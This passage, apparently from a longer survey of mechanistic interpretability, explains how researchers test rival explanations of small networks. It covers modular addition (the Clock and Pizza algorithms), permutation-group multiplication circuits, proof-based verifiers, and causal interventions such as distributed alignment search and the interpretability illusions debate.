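The baseline has to be the best solution without superposition for the same labels and the same loss. The figure of 0.0833 assumed clean labels, but the original MLP had effectively trained on mixed ones, so the comparison was unequal. The baseline also has to include any simple improvements, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested a version of the naive solution that adds a constant offset to the ignored outputs. It was only about 7 percent better, and its loss was still 26 times the trained network's.

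It also helps to remove possible confounds one at a time. The researchers first removed the residual connection while keeping squared error, and this change alone didn't produce superposition. They then changed the loss, which isolated its effect. They also restored the random 1,000-dimensional embedding without the residual connection, and the network learned the same kind of codewords. In a larger network with 1,000 functions and 500 neurons, the errors were again spread evenly, but the researchers did not check for codewords.

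An explanation is more convincing if it can be used to rebuild the network. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) showed that measuring the geometry of the code is not enough. The paper calculated the lowest average interference that a linear readout can achieve for a given number of features and dimensions. In its experiments on small networks, codes trained with fourth-power loss came within 0.02 percent of this minimum, while codes trained with squared error had roughly 19 to 32 times as much interference. This supports the finding that the loss matters, but untrained random codes also came within 0.05 percent of the minimum.

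## Deciding between rival algorithms for modular addition and group multiplication

Modular addition wraps around at a fixed number, the modulus, as the hours do on a clock, so 8 + 6 is 2 modulo 12. Small networks trained on this task are among the most thoroughly studied in interpretability research. Researchers agree on much of what the networks' weights contain, but have disagreed about which algorithm they carry out.

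### A Fourier basis for the inputs

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. Given two numbers a and b from 0 to 112, the model assigns a score, called a logit, to every possible answer c. They trained it on 30 percent of the possible pairs. It soon memorised those pairs, but answered the others correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a kind of delay known as grokking.

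The raw input has one coordinate for each number, so anything in the network that depends on a is a list of 113 values. The Fourier basis describes such a list as a sum of waves. It contains a constant and, for each frequency k from 1 to 56, the two waves

cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113

For each frequency k from 1 to 56, the Fourier basis has a sine wave and a cosine wave that complete k cycles over the 113 numbers. Together with the constant, these waves make 1 + 2 × 56 = 113 perpendicular directions. The Fourier basis therefore rotates the coordinates of the possible inputs rather than those of the neurons. A wave of one frequency may have 113 nonzero values in the original coordinates, but it has at most two in the Fourier basis.

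In this basis, the network's embeddings had substantial values at only 6 of the 56 frequencies. Later parts of the network used five of these: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The right waves depend on the operation. Networks trained to multiply modulo a prime appear to use every frequency, which suggested that their algorithm was different and harder to interpret. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that the weights become sparse if the numbers are first reordered as successive powers of one number. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, 1. Since 4 is the fourth power and 5 is the fifth, their product is the ninth. Powers repeat every six steps, so the ninth power equals the third, which is 6. This matches the remainder when 4 × 5 = 20 is divided by 7. Multiplying numbers therefore amounts to adding their exponents, and waves over the exponents reveal the same kind of algorithm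 as in modular addition.

### Adding angles

Nanda and colleagues describe the algorithm for addition as follows:

1. The embeddings place a and b on a circle at the angles wa and wb, by storing the cosine and sine of each.
2. The attention and MLP layers compute the cosine and sine of the combined angle, using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each candidate c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc). This step is linear because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed weights.
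4. The logit for c is a weighted sum of these cosines over the key frequencies.

The cosine in step 3 reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. A single frequency is enough in principle, but the margin over the closest wrong answer is tiny. Frequency 14 completes 14 × 8/113 = 112/113 of a cycle over 8 numbers, so an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.9985, only about 0.0015 below the correct answer. Every other frequency has the same problem at some other distance, because 113 is prime.

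Adding frequencies fixes this. At frequency 35, the answer that is off by 8 scores −0.990, so its total over the two frequencies is about 0.01, while the correct answer totals 2.

The researchers tested the account by removing or replacing parts of the network.

| Change | Effect on loss |
|---|---|
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with single-frequency formulas | Rises 3% |
| Keep only the five key frequencies in the logits | Falls 70% |
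| Keep only the 10 MLP directions that the output weights read (a cosine and a sine per frequency) | Falls 50% |
| Remove those 10 directions | Rises to 5.27, worse than guessing |

The last row is the strongest evidence, since the network fails without these directions. The improvements suggest that the researchers removed mostly noise, but the gains are small in absolute terms because the original loss was only 0.00000024.

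Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same method, each with a different set of three or four key frequencies. The number also depends on how the network is trained. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) changed the learning rule for networks that add modulo 31, and their performance came to depend on more frequencies.

### Neurons grouped by frequency

The neuron basis is partly right for this network. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with a single frequency explains more than 85 percent of the variance in activation. The output weights of these neurons also keep the frequencies separate. For example, the 44 neurons tuned to frequency 14 affect the logits almost entirely through waves of that frequency.

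Within a group, however, all 44 neurons jointly represent the same two numbers, cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)). *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) found that each neuron in such networks has its own phase (the point where its wave starts) and that the phases are spread evenly over a group.

A simplified neuron shows why a group is needed. Suppose its activation is

ReLU(cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ))

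where φ and ψ are its phases for the two inputs, and its output weight for candidate c is cos(wc + φ + ψ). The ReLU turns the sum of two waves into a mixture of many waves, including the one that the algorithm needs. If the phases vary independently across many neurons, the unwanted waves average out, leaving a multiple of cos(w(a + b − c)). *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that with random phases such a network gives the correct answer with a probability that approaches 1 as neurons are added.

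The features in this network align with groups of neurons, so an analyst has to study each group as a whole. The group here uses 44 neurons to represent two dimensions, so it isn't in superposition. An analyst who looked at a single neuron could easily call it polysemantic, because it responds to many pairs of numbers with different sums.

### Clock and Pizza

Nanda and colleagues found that attention does some of the multiplication needed to compute cos(wa)cos(wb), because a head multiplies its attention weights, which depend on the inputs, by the values it moves. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) investigated what happens when attention can't do this by training two transformers to add modulo 59. Model B had ordinary attention. Model A had constant attention weights, so its attention could only add the embeddings of the two numbers.

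They called the angle-adding algorithm the Clock, and found that Model A used another, which they named the Pizza. The Pizza averages the two points on the circle:

½(cos(wa) + cos(wb), sin(wa) + sin(wb)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The right-hand side contains the sum a + b at half the angle, multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference a − b. All the pairs below add up to 2 on an ordinary clock face.

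| Pair | Length after adding angles (Clock) | Length of the average (Pizza) | Direction of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 30° |
| 0 and 2 | 1 | 0.87 | 30° |
| 11 and 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 30° |
| 5 and 9 | 1 | 0.5 | 210° |
| 4 and 10 | 1 | 0 | None |

The averages for each possible answer lie on their own line through the centre. The regions closest to each line look like pairs of opposite pizza slices. The line for 2 runs through 30° and 210°, and doubling either angle gives 60°, the position of 2 on the clock. The network can approximate this doubling with absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Each absolute value takes two ReLUs, as in the four-neuron network that multiplies two numbers.

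The two algorithms therefore produce different logits:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The Pizza algorithm fails when a and b are opposite on the circle, because their average is then at the centre whatever their sum. An odd modulus has no exact opposites, but nearly opposite pairs still give weak logits. Other frequencies help because they arrange the numbers in a different order around the circle. Zhong and colleagues found that Model A was 32.8 percent accurate when they kept only one circle of its embeddings and 91.4 percent accurate when they kept three. Model B reached 100 percent with three.

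They used two measures to tell the algorithms apart:

- **Gradient symmetricity** compares how a logit responds to small changes in each of the two embeddings. The Pizza uses only their sum, so the two responses should be identical, with a cosine similarity of 1. For an ideal Clock, the similarity is cos(w(a − b)), which averages 0 over all pairs.
- **Distance irrelevance** measures whether the logit of the correct answer is independent of a − b. It is the average standard deviation among pairs with the same difference, divided by the standard deviation among all pairs. The Pizza should score low because the difference determines much of the logit.

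Model A scored 0.99 for gradient symmetricity and 0.17 for distance irrelevance, while Model B scored 0.33 and 0.85. When the researchers isolated one circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance in Model A's logits, compared with 75 percent for the Clock formula. This is strong evidence that Model A uses the Pizza algorithm. The evidence that Model B uses the Clock algorithm is weaker, because its gradient symmetricity of 0.33 is well above the ideal value of 0.

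As the researchers increased how much of the ordinary attention a network kept, the networks shifted from Pizza to Clock. Wider networks needed more attention to shift. Some networks scored in between, possibly because they used the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. The comparison also leaves out many networks, because only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings. The others had embeddings shaped like lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers did not analyse in detail.

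### One algorithm or two?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. The paper relates this algorithm to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder restricts the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and only 10 is in both cosets.

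A prime modulus such as 113 has no smaller factors except 1 that would give exact cosets, so the researchers define approximate ones. At frequency 14, numbers that are 8 apart are almost one full cycle apart, so a neuron that responds strongly to 0 also responds strongly to 8, 16, 105 and 97, and these numbers form an approximate coset. Frequency 35 groups numbers that are 42 apart, which puts 0 and 8 almost as far from each other as possible. Each frequency narrows down the answer, and when the logits from all the frequencies are added, the number that fits them all gets the highest total.

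This account predicts how many frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues proved that when frequencies are chosen at random, a number proportional to the logarithm of the modulus gives a comfortable margin. The counts in trained networks with learned embeddings closely followed a logarithmic curve. With a modulus of 66, which is not prime, networks of every type favoured frequencies that produce exact cosets.

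Calling this a single algorithm doesn't show whether a network uses the Clock or the Pizza, because the definition of approximate cosets is broad enough to include both. The researchers acknowledge in their proof that any neuron whose input is a wave of this kind satisfies their theorem. The results on the number and choice of frequencies are more informative because they could have turned out differently.

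*On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) disputes the Clock more directly. It studies the values of MLP neurons just before the ReLU, which are approximately cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ). If each neuron has the same phase for both inputs (φ = ψ), the values of a whole group of neurons form a two-dimensional disc, as in the Pizza. If the two phases are independent, the values form a torus (a doughnut-shaped surface) in four-dimensional space. A Clock that finished adding the angles before the MLP would produce a circle.

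The phases also explain the Pizza's extra factor, |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. Averaging over a group of neurons leaves a multiple of |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)) when φ and ψ are equal, but this factor disappears when they are independent. Gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance may therefore partly measure whether the phases match.

Phases nearly always matched in hundreds of trained networks, whichever kind of attention the networks used. The researchers also examined a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In the frequency group they show, two principal components explained more than 99 percent of the variance, and the points formed a disc. The researchers conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

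This conclusion seems too strong. When they repeated the two measures, they found a very large difference in gradient symmetricity between networks with constant and ordinary attention, although the ranges overlapped. They also report that some neurons in networks with ordinary attention receive a wave in a + b before the ReLU, so attention has already done some of the multiplication. When Zhong and colleagues isolated a circle in Model B, its accuracy didn't depend on a − b, which the Pizza algorithm alone does not predict. The evidence better fits a range of networks in which attention does varying amounts of the multiplication than it fits two separate algorithms or a single one.

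### The level at which the accounts conflict

McCracken and colleagues use the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of description to explain why earlier researchers disagreed. The computational level describes what problem a system solves, the algorithmic level describes how it solves it, and the implementational level describes how the physical parts carry out the steps. In these networks, it helps to divide the algorithmic level into a strategy for the whole network and a procedure for each frequency.

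| Level | Description | Do the accounts conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Add modulo p | No |
| Strategy of the whole network | Score the answers at several frequencies and add the scores | No |
| Procedure within one frequency | Multiply in attention, or add vectors and use ReLUs | Yes |
| Individual neurons | Waves of one frequency with various phases | Mostly no |

Zhong and colleagues report two algorithms and McCracken and colleagues report one, but they can both be right because they use the word "algorithm" differently. Zhong and colleagues mean the procedure within one frequency, while McCracken and colleagues mean the strategy of the whole network.

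Nanda and colleagues fitted neuron activations after the ReLU with products of waves, while McCracken and colleagues fitted the values before the ReLU with sums of waves. The two formulas are compatible because applying a ReLU to a sum of waves creates the products.

The remaining disagreement is about how much of the multiplication is complete before the ReLU. Nanda and colleagues attributed the multiplication to the attention and MLP layers together, so finding a disc before the ReLU contradicts the strict version of the Clock more than it contradicts their original account. More than one algorithm may also fit the same network equally well, so a good fit within one frequency doesn't rule out the alternatives.

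### From addition to permutations

A group is a set of elements with an associative rule for combining any two of them, where one element changes nothing and every element has an inverse. The numbers modulo 113 form a group under addition. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects also form a group, called S₅. In S₅, the product ab means applying rearrangement b and then a, and the order matters, unlike in addition. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) describes the learning task as completing a 120 × 120 multiplication table from 40 percent of its entries.

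Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks solve group multiplication with a generalisation of the Fourier method. A representation assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each group element a so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). In the proposed algorithm, the embeddings store ρ(a) and ρ(b) for an irreducible representation, meaning one that cannot be split into smaller ones. The MLP multiplies these matrices, and the logit for c is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(abc⁻¹). The trace is largest when c = ab, because abc⁻¹ is then the identity. For addition modulo 113, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), as in the Fourier method.

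Their main network, trained on S₅, relied on two irreducible representations, "standard" and "sign". The standard representation assigns each rearrangement a 4 × 4 matrix whose trace is the number of objects left in place minus 1. The sign representation is 1 for a rearrangement made of an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd number.

| Effect of abc⁻¹ | Standard | Sign | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
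| None (c is correct) | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Swaps two objects | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Cycles three objects | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Swaps two pairs | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cycles four objects | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Cycles five objects | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cycles three and swaps the other two | −1 | −1 | −2 |

If the network weighted the two traces equally, combining them would raise the correct answer's lead from 2 to 3, much as extra frequencies do in modular addition. The two traces explained 84.8 percent of the variance in the network's logits, and removing the rest of the variance did not change the loss. Which representations a network learned depended on its random starting weights, just as the frequencies did in modular addition. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still lists predicting which representations a network will learn as an open problem.

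In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same task and reported a different algorithm, based on subgroups. A subgroup is a smaller group within a group, such as the 24 rearrangements in S₅ that leave object 5 in place. Its cosets divide the 120 elements of S₅ into five sets of 24, according to where each element sends object 5. If b sends object 5 to position 2, and a moves whatever is in position 2 to position 4, then ab sends object 5 to position 4. This leaves 24 possible answers, and similar facts about other objects narrow them further. The researchers concluded that circuits based on such subgroups carry out the multiplication in S₅ and the larger group S₆.

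Both teams could point to real structure in the weights, so finding that structure was not enough to decide between the two algorithms.

### A circuit that explains both findings

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found a pattern in the weights that connects the two accounts (*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, 2024). In the standard representation of S₅, the group of rearrangements of five objects, five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions stand for the objects. The matrix of a rearrangement moves these vectors as the rearrangement moves the objects. An analyst can therefore describe the same weights in terms of matrices or in terms of cosets, which record where each vector goes.

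The proposed circuit has a neuron for every pair of these vectors, bᵢ and bⱼ. The neuron takes one reading from the first input's matrix and another from the second's, and applies a ReLU to their difference. If x and y are the inputs and z is a candidate answer, the circuit's logit simplifies to

−Σᵢⱼ (bᵢ · ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)bⱼ) ReLU(sᵢ − sⱼ)

The numbers sᵢ are the readouts of the five vectors along a fixed direction that the network has learned.

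If the vectors have length 1, the dot product of two different ones is −¼. Suppose x⁻¹zy⁻¹ moves object j to position π(j). The logit is then

¼T − (5/4) Σⱼ ReLU(s_π(j) − sⱼ)

where T is the sum of ReLU(sᵢ − sⱼ) over all pairs. When z is correct, no object moves, so the subtracted sum is zero. When z is wrong and the five readouts all differ, at least one object moves to a position with a higher readout, which lowers the logit. For example, if the readouts are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the correct answer scores 5, and an answer that swaps the first two objects scores 3.75.

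The circuit therefore finds the right answer without a separate step that multiplies two matrices, the main part of the algorithm Chughtai and colleagues proposed. Their traces still describe much of the output, and the cosets Stander and colleagues found correspond to the movements of the five vectors. The two earlier teams disagreed about the procedure, though they had studied much of the same structure.

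### Testing an explanation by what it can prove

Wu and colleagues also proposed a way to compare explanations without relying on judgement. A good explanation should make it possible to prove that the network is accurate without running it on every input. They wrote a verifier, a program that takes the network's weights and an explanation and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy. The guarantee must hold even if the explanation is wrong, so a poor explanation produces a low minimum, not a false one.

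The verifier works in three steps:

1. It uses the explanation to build an idealised version of the network.
2. It calculates how far the correct answer leads in the idealised version.
3. It calculates an upper limit on how much the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones.

If the correct answer leads by 4 in the idealised network, and no real logit differs from its idealised value by more than 1, the correct answer still leads by at least 2 in the real network.

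A verifier can trivially give a valid guarantee by returning a minimum accuracy of zero, which is fast but useless, or by running the network on every pair of inputs, which gives the exact accuracy but needs no explanation. An explanation is useful if it lets the verifier guarantee high accuracy in less time than checking every pair. For S₅, the verifier based on the new circuit ran three times faster than checking every pair and guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the trained networks. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone.

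For those 45 percent, this is stronger evidence than a high correlation between predicted and actual logits, because the proof accounts for every difference between the explanation and the network. For the other 55 percent, the circuit may be wrong or incomplete, or the limits in step 3 may be too loose. The failure of the earlier explanations is weaker evidence against them than the success of the new one is in its favor, since someone might still find a better way to turn the earlier ones into proofs.

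A guarantee of accuracy also doesn't show that an explanation is the only correct one, because different explanations could support equally good proofs. Wu and colleagues cite a similar result for modular addition, in which another team treated the sum over a group of ReLU neurons as an approximate integral and used this to bound the network's error. That explanation covers how neurons with different phases work together, which the names Clock and Pizza don't describe.

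## Checking a proposed algorithm and basis by intervention

An analyst may be able to read a property from a layer even if the network never uses that property. Olah gave the example of a linear probe for "red" in Thorpe's local code, where each neuron stands for one combination of colour and shape.

An intervention can distinguish a code with one neuron for each combination of colour and shape from a semi-local code, which has separate neurons for colours and shapes. Suppose the input is a green square, and the analyst moves the activation vector along the probe directions until the "green" probe outputs 0 and the "red" probe outputs 1. In the first code, the smallest change that does this adds 0.25 to each of the four neurons for red shapes and subtracts 0.25 from each of the four for green shapes. The "green square" neuron is still the most active, at 0.75, and all four neurons for red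 shapes are slightly active. In the semi-local code, turning "green" off and "red" on gives exactly the vector for a red square.

### Three interventions on a two-neuron network

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use a network small enough to check by hand. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden neurons have no nonlinear function and simply rotate the inputs by 20 degrees:

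h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The output is "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which happens only for the input (1, 1), where h₁ is 0.60, h₂ is 1.28 and the total is 1.88. The proposed algorithm stores each input in its own variable and checks whether both are true. A natural first guess is that h₁ holds the first variable and h₂ the second.

Ablation means removing a component, often by setting its activation to zero, and measuring what changes. If we set h₁ to zero for the input (1, 1), the total drops to 1.28 and the output becomes "false". The network therefore needs h₁ to get this answer, but the result doesn't show what h₁ represents.

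Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its value on another input. For example, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes running a language model on "The Colosseum is in" with one component's activation taken from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in". If the model now answers "Paris", that component matters for recalling the location. Barez and colleagues treat ablation as a test of whether a component is necessary and patching as a test of whether it is sufficient. Ablation can miss a necessary function if later components compensate for the loss.

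An interchange intervention uses the same kind of swap to test an algorithm. The analyst swaps a variable in the algorithm, swaps the matching activations in the network, and compares the two outputs. With (0, 1) as the base input and (1, 1) as the source, moving the first variable from source to base makes both variables true, so the algorithm outputs "true". In the network, h₁ becomes 0.60 and h₂ stays at 0.94. Their total is only 1.54, so the network outputs "false".

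The guess failed because it used the wrong basis. Rotating the hidden vector back by 20 degrees gives two coordinates, y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ and y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂, which equal the two inputs. If we swap y₁ and return to the neuron basis, the hidden vector is (0.60, 1.28) and the output is "true", as predicted.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the prediction. It is 100 percent for y₁ and 94 percent for h₁, because only one of the 16 possible pairs of inputs gives the wrong output for h₁. A network that always output "false" would score 75 percent. A wrong basis can therefore get a high score, and the baseline may be well above zero.

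The formal standard, called causal abstraction, requires every swap to match. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) criticises this all-or-nothing definition because it makes partly correct explanations hard to compare.

### Learning the rotation

In the two-neuron network, the weights reveal the rotation. For networks where they don't, Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a rotation matrix R from the interventions themselves:

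1. Choose a variable in the algorithm, a layer of the network, and the number of coordinates, k, that might hold the variable.
2. Pick a base input and a source input. Run the algorithm on the base, but give the variable its value from the source, and record the output.
3. Run the network on both inputs up to the chosen layer, and multiply both activation vectors by R.
4. Replace the first k coordinates of the rotated base vector with those of the rotated source vector, then undo the rotation.
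5. Run the rest of the network from this new vector and compare its output with the algorithm's.
6. Adjust R by gradient descent to reduce the difference. Keep the network's own weights fixed, and repeat with other pairs.

The other coordinates keep their base values. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes them as including a subspace for activity irrelevant to the algorithm. The right size k is usually unknown. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) repeats the search with different sizes and keeps the best, while *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns the size along with the rotation.

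Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that receives two pairs of objects. The correct output is "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. They compared three algorithms that all solve the task but store different intermediate values. The table gives IIA for the first of three layers, in a network with 16 neurons per layer. Chance is about 0.50.

| Values the algorithm stores | Best match to neurons | DAS, k = 8 |
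|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Which object comes first | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The first algorithm fits perfectly in a rotated basis but poorly in the neuron basis. These scores come from the data used to train the rotation, so they may be too high. But the low score in the last row shows that DAS couldn't fit every algorithm to this network.

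A proposed variable can get a perfect score and still be too coarse a description of what the network stores. A second experiment used BERT, a Google language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another. The two sentences in each pair differed by one word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a variable for whether the first word implies the second, with an IIA of 1.00. But a second rotation split this variable almost perfectly into separate representations of the two words, so BERT had stored both words at that location rather than the relation between them. The same check on the small network found no representation of the individual objects inside the variable for whether a pair matches.

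### Dormant pathways

Makelov and colleagues showed that a swap can change the output as predicted, but through a route the network doesn't normally use. In their simplest example, a network copies a number x through three hidden neurons. The hidden vector is (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃.

The third neuron carries x to the output. The first also varies with x, but its outgoing weight is zero, so it is disconnected. The second has a large outgoing weight, but its activation is always zero, so it is dormant.

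If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, swapping the third neuron changes the hidden vector from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5. If we instead swap the readout along (0.71, 0.71, 0), halfway between the first two neurons, the hidden vector becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 5. The source and base differ along this direction only because of the first neuron, which is disconnected from the output. But the swap also changes the dormant second neuron, which changes the output. Swapping either the first or second neuron alone would have no effect.

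Transformer MLPs have many activation directions that don't affect their output. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space are disconnected from its output.

Makelov and colleagues looked for a real case in GPT-2 Small, using unfinished sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go shopping and John then gives something to someone. The model should complete this one with "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write the order of the names to the residual stream, where later heads read it. The layer-8 MLP seemed to contribute little. The researchers used DAS to find a direction for name order in that MLP and another in the residual stream just after it.

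The table shows the percentage by which each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. At 100 percent, the model would have no preference on average, and above 100 percent it would prefer the wrong name.

| What the researchers swapped | Layer-8 MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the connected part of that direction | 13.5% | 127.5% |
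| All activations at that site | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, removing the disconnected part eliminates most of the effect. In the residual stream, the connected part is the part that three of the later heads can read. Removing the disconnected part there hardly changes the effect, which supports the claim that the model normally uses the residual stream direction.

### The reply

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects to calling these directions illusions and argues that a test that removes the disconnected part would also reject good directions. In the three-neuron network, the connected part of the third neuron's direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this part raises the output by only 0.8, from 1 to 1.8, which is 20 percent of the original effect.

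That figure depends on leaving the shortened arrow at its new length. If we rescale it to length 1, as the original code did, the swap gives the hidden vector (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the full output of 5. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would strengthen their point, but here it removes the loss. The connected part of the misleading direction points the same way and also produces 5, so the test still can't distinguish the good direction from the misleading one in this network.

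The three-neuron example also depends on the choice of basis. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the hidden layer can make the misleading direction play the role of the third neuron. Their argument about GPT-2 relies on treating MLPs and attention heads as separate components, which they justify by the different jobs these components seem to do.

The two groups also disagree about the size of the MLP effect. Swapping the MLP direction made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2 percent of cases. Wu and colleagues read this as a failure to find any structure, and note that DAS reached about 85 percent in demanding tests on another language model, Alpaca. They add that the preference measure can fall by half without changing any answer, for instance if the correct name's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had defended this measure in their original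 paper because several components often contribute to the same signal, so a component matters if swapping it consistently removes about half of the preference.

Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and got similar results, with an IIA of 4 percent for the MLP and 70 percent for the residual stream, so the dispute is mainly about interpretation. A direction that works through a dormant pathway may still be useful for controlling the output. Swapping all of the MLP's activations is more informative about where GPT-2 represents name order, because it doesn't rely on the disputed test. That swap slightly strengthened the correct answer. The MLP could still contain two signals that normally cancel, but Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely.

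### Joining two unrelated directions

The second direction doesn't have to be dormant. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that correctly uses "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. They add a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing weights, so the model's behaviour stays the same. An analyst then tests the false rule that the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural.

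Let the gender neuron be −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and let a direction that the model really uses be −1 for singular and 1 for plural. The base sentence is about one man and the source is about one woman, so their values are (−1, −1) and (1, −1). A linear map that is more flexible than a rotation can read along one direction and write along another. If it reads only gender but writes equally to both coordinates, the swap adds the gender difference of 2 to each and gives (1, 1). The model then chooses "are", as the false rule predicts.

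Swapping between two sentences about women would leave the verb as "is", so testing a wider range of pairs would expose this rule. A false account is harder to catch if it already agrees with the network's normal outputs. Sutter, Yao and colleagues report that DAS found such spurious features in pretrained models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Using a linear map therefore doesn't guarantee that the input side and output side of a proposed variable belong together inside the network.

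### Flexible maps and multiple explanations

The problem becomes much worse with unrestricted nonlinear maps. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that almost any network can then match any algorithm, assuming that the network solves the task, every input gives a different activation vector, and every possible output has an activation vector that produces it. Under these conditions, a map can work like a lookup table, because the activation vectors identify the exact inputs behind a swap and the map can return a vector that produces whatever output the algorithm requires.

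In practice, such maps also reach a high IIA on networks that can't do the task. On the task with two pairs of objects, a flexible map reached an IIA above 80 percent in a network with random weights. In a trained network, linear maps did much worse in the third layer than in the first, as Geiger and colleagues had found, but flexible maps did almost perfectly in both, which hid the difference between the layers.

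Even without flexible maps, one network can fit many explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another checks whether the first is true but not the second, or the second but not the first. Both always give the right answer, but their intermediate values differ.

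The network was small enough for the researchers to list its possible circuits. They ran each circuit as a separate network, with everything outside it deleted. Eighty-five circuits computed XOR perfectly, and they had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates each. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched the algorithms' variables. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), including some for each algorithm.

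As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Training one network to compute several logic gates reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. Choosing the circuit with the fewest parts still left more than one explanation.

These counts probably exaggerate the problem for richer tasks. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise added in training, so there are few chances to contradict a wrong explanation. But the researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones.

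### How well the safeguards work

Restricting the map to rotations rules out the lookup table. Sutter and colleagues tested maps on a language model with 410 million parameters at stages throughout its training, using the task of naming the recipient. Their most flexible map scored almost perfectly at every stage. The linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy but sometimes exceeded it. A rotation can also miss variables that the network encodes nonlinearly, and restricting the map to rotations doesn't stop the search from finding dormant pathways, since DAS found the MLP direction with a rotation.

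Running the same search on a random network is a useful control if the network is a similar size. Geiger and colleagues found that DAS couldn't raise IIA in small random networks, but could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input. Makelov and colleagues randomised only the MLP's weights in GPT-2. DAS found a direction with a stronger effect than with the trained weights, so its success couldn't depend on anything that MLP had learned. Randomising the whole model might have hidden this, because the effect also relies on trained layers before and after the MLP.

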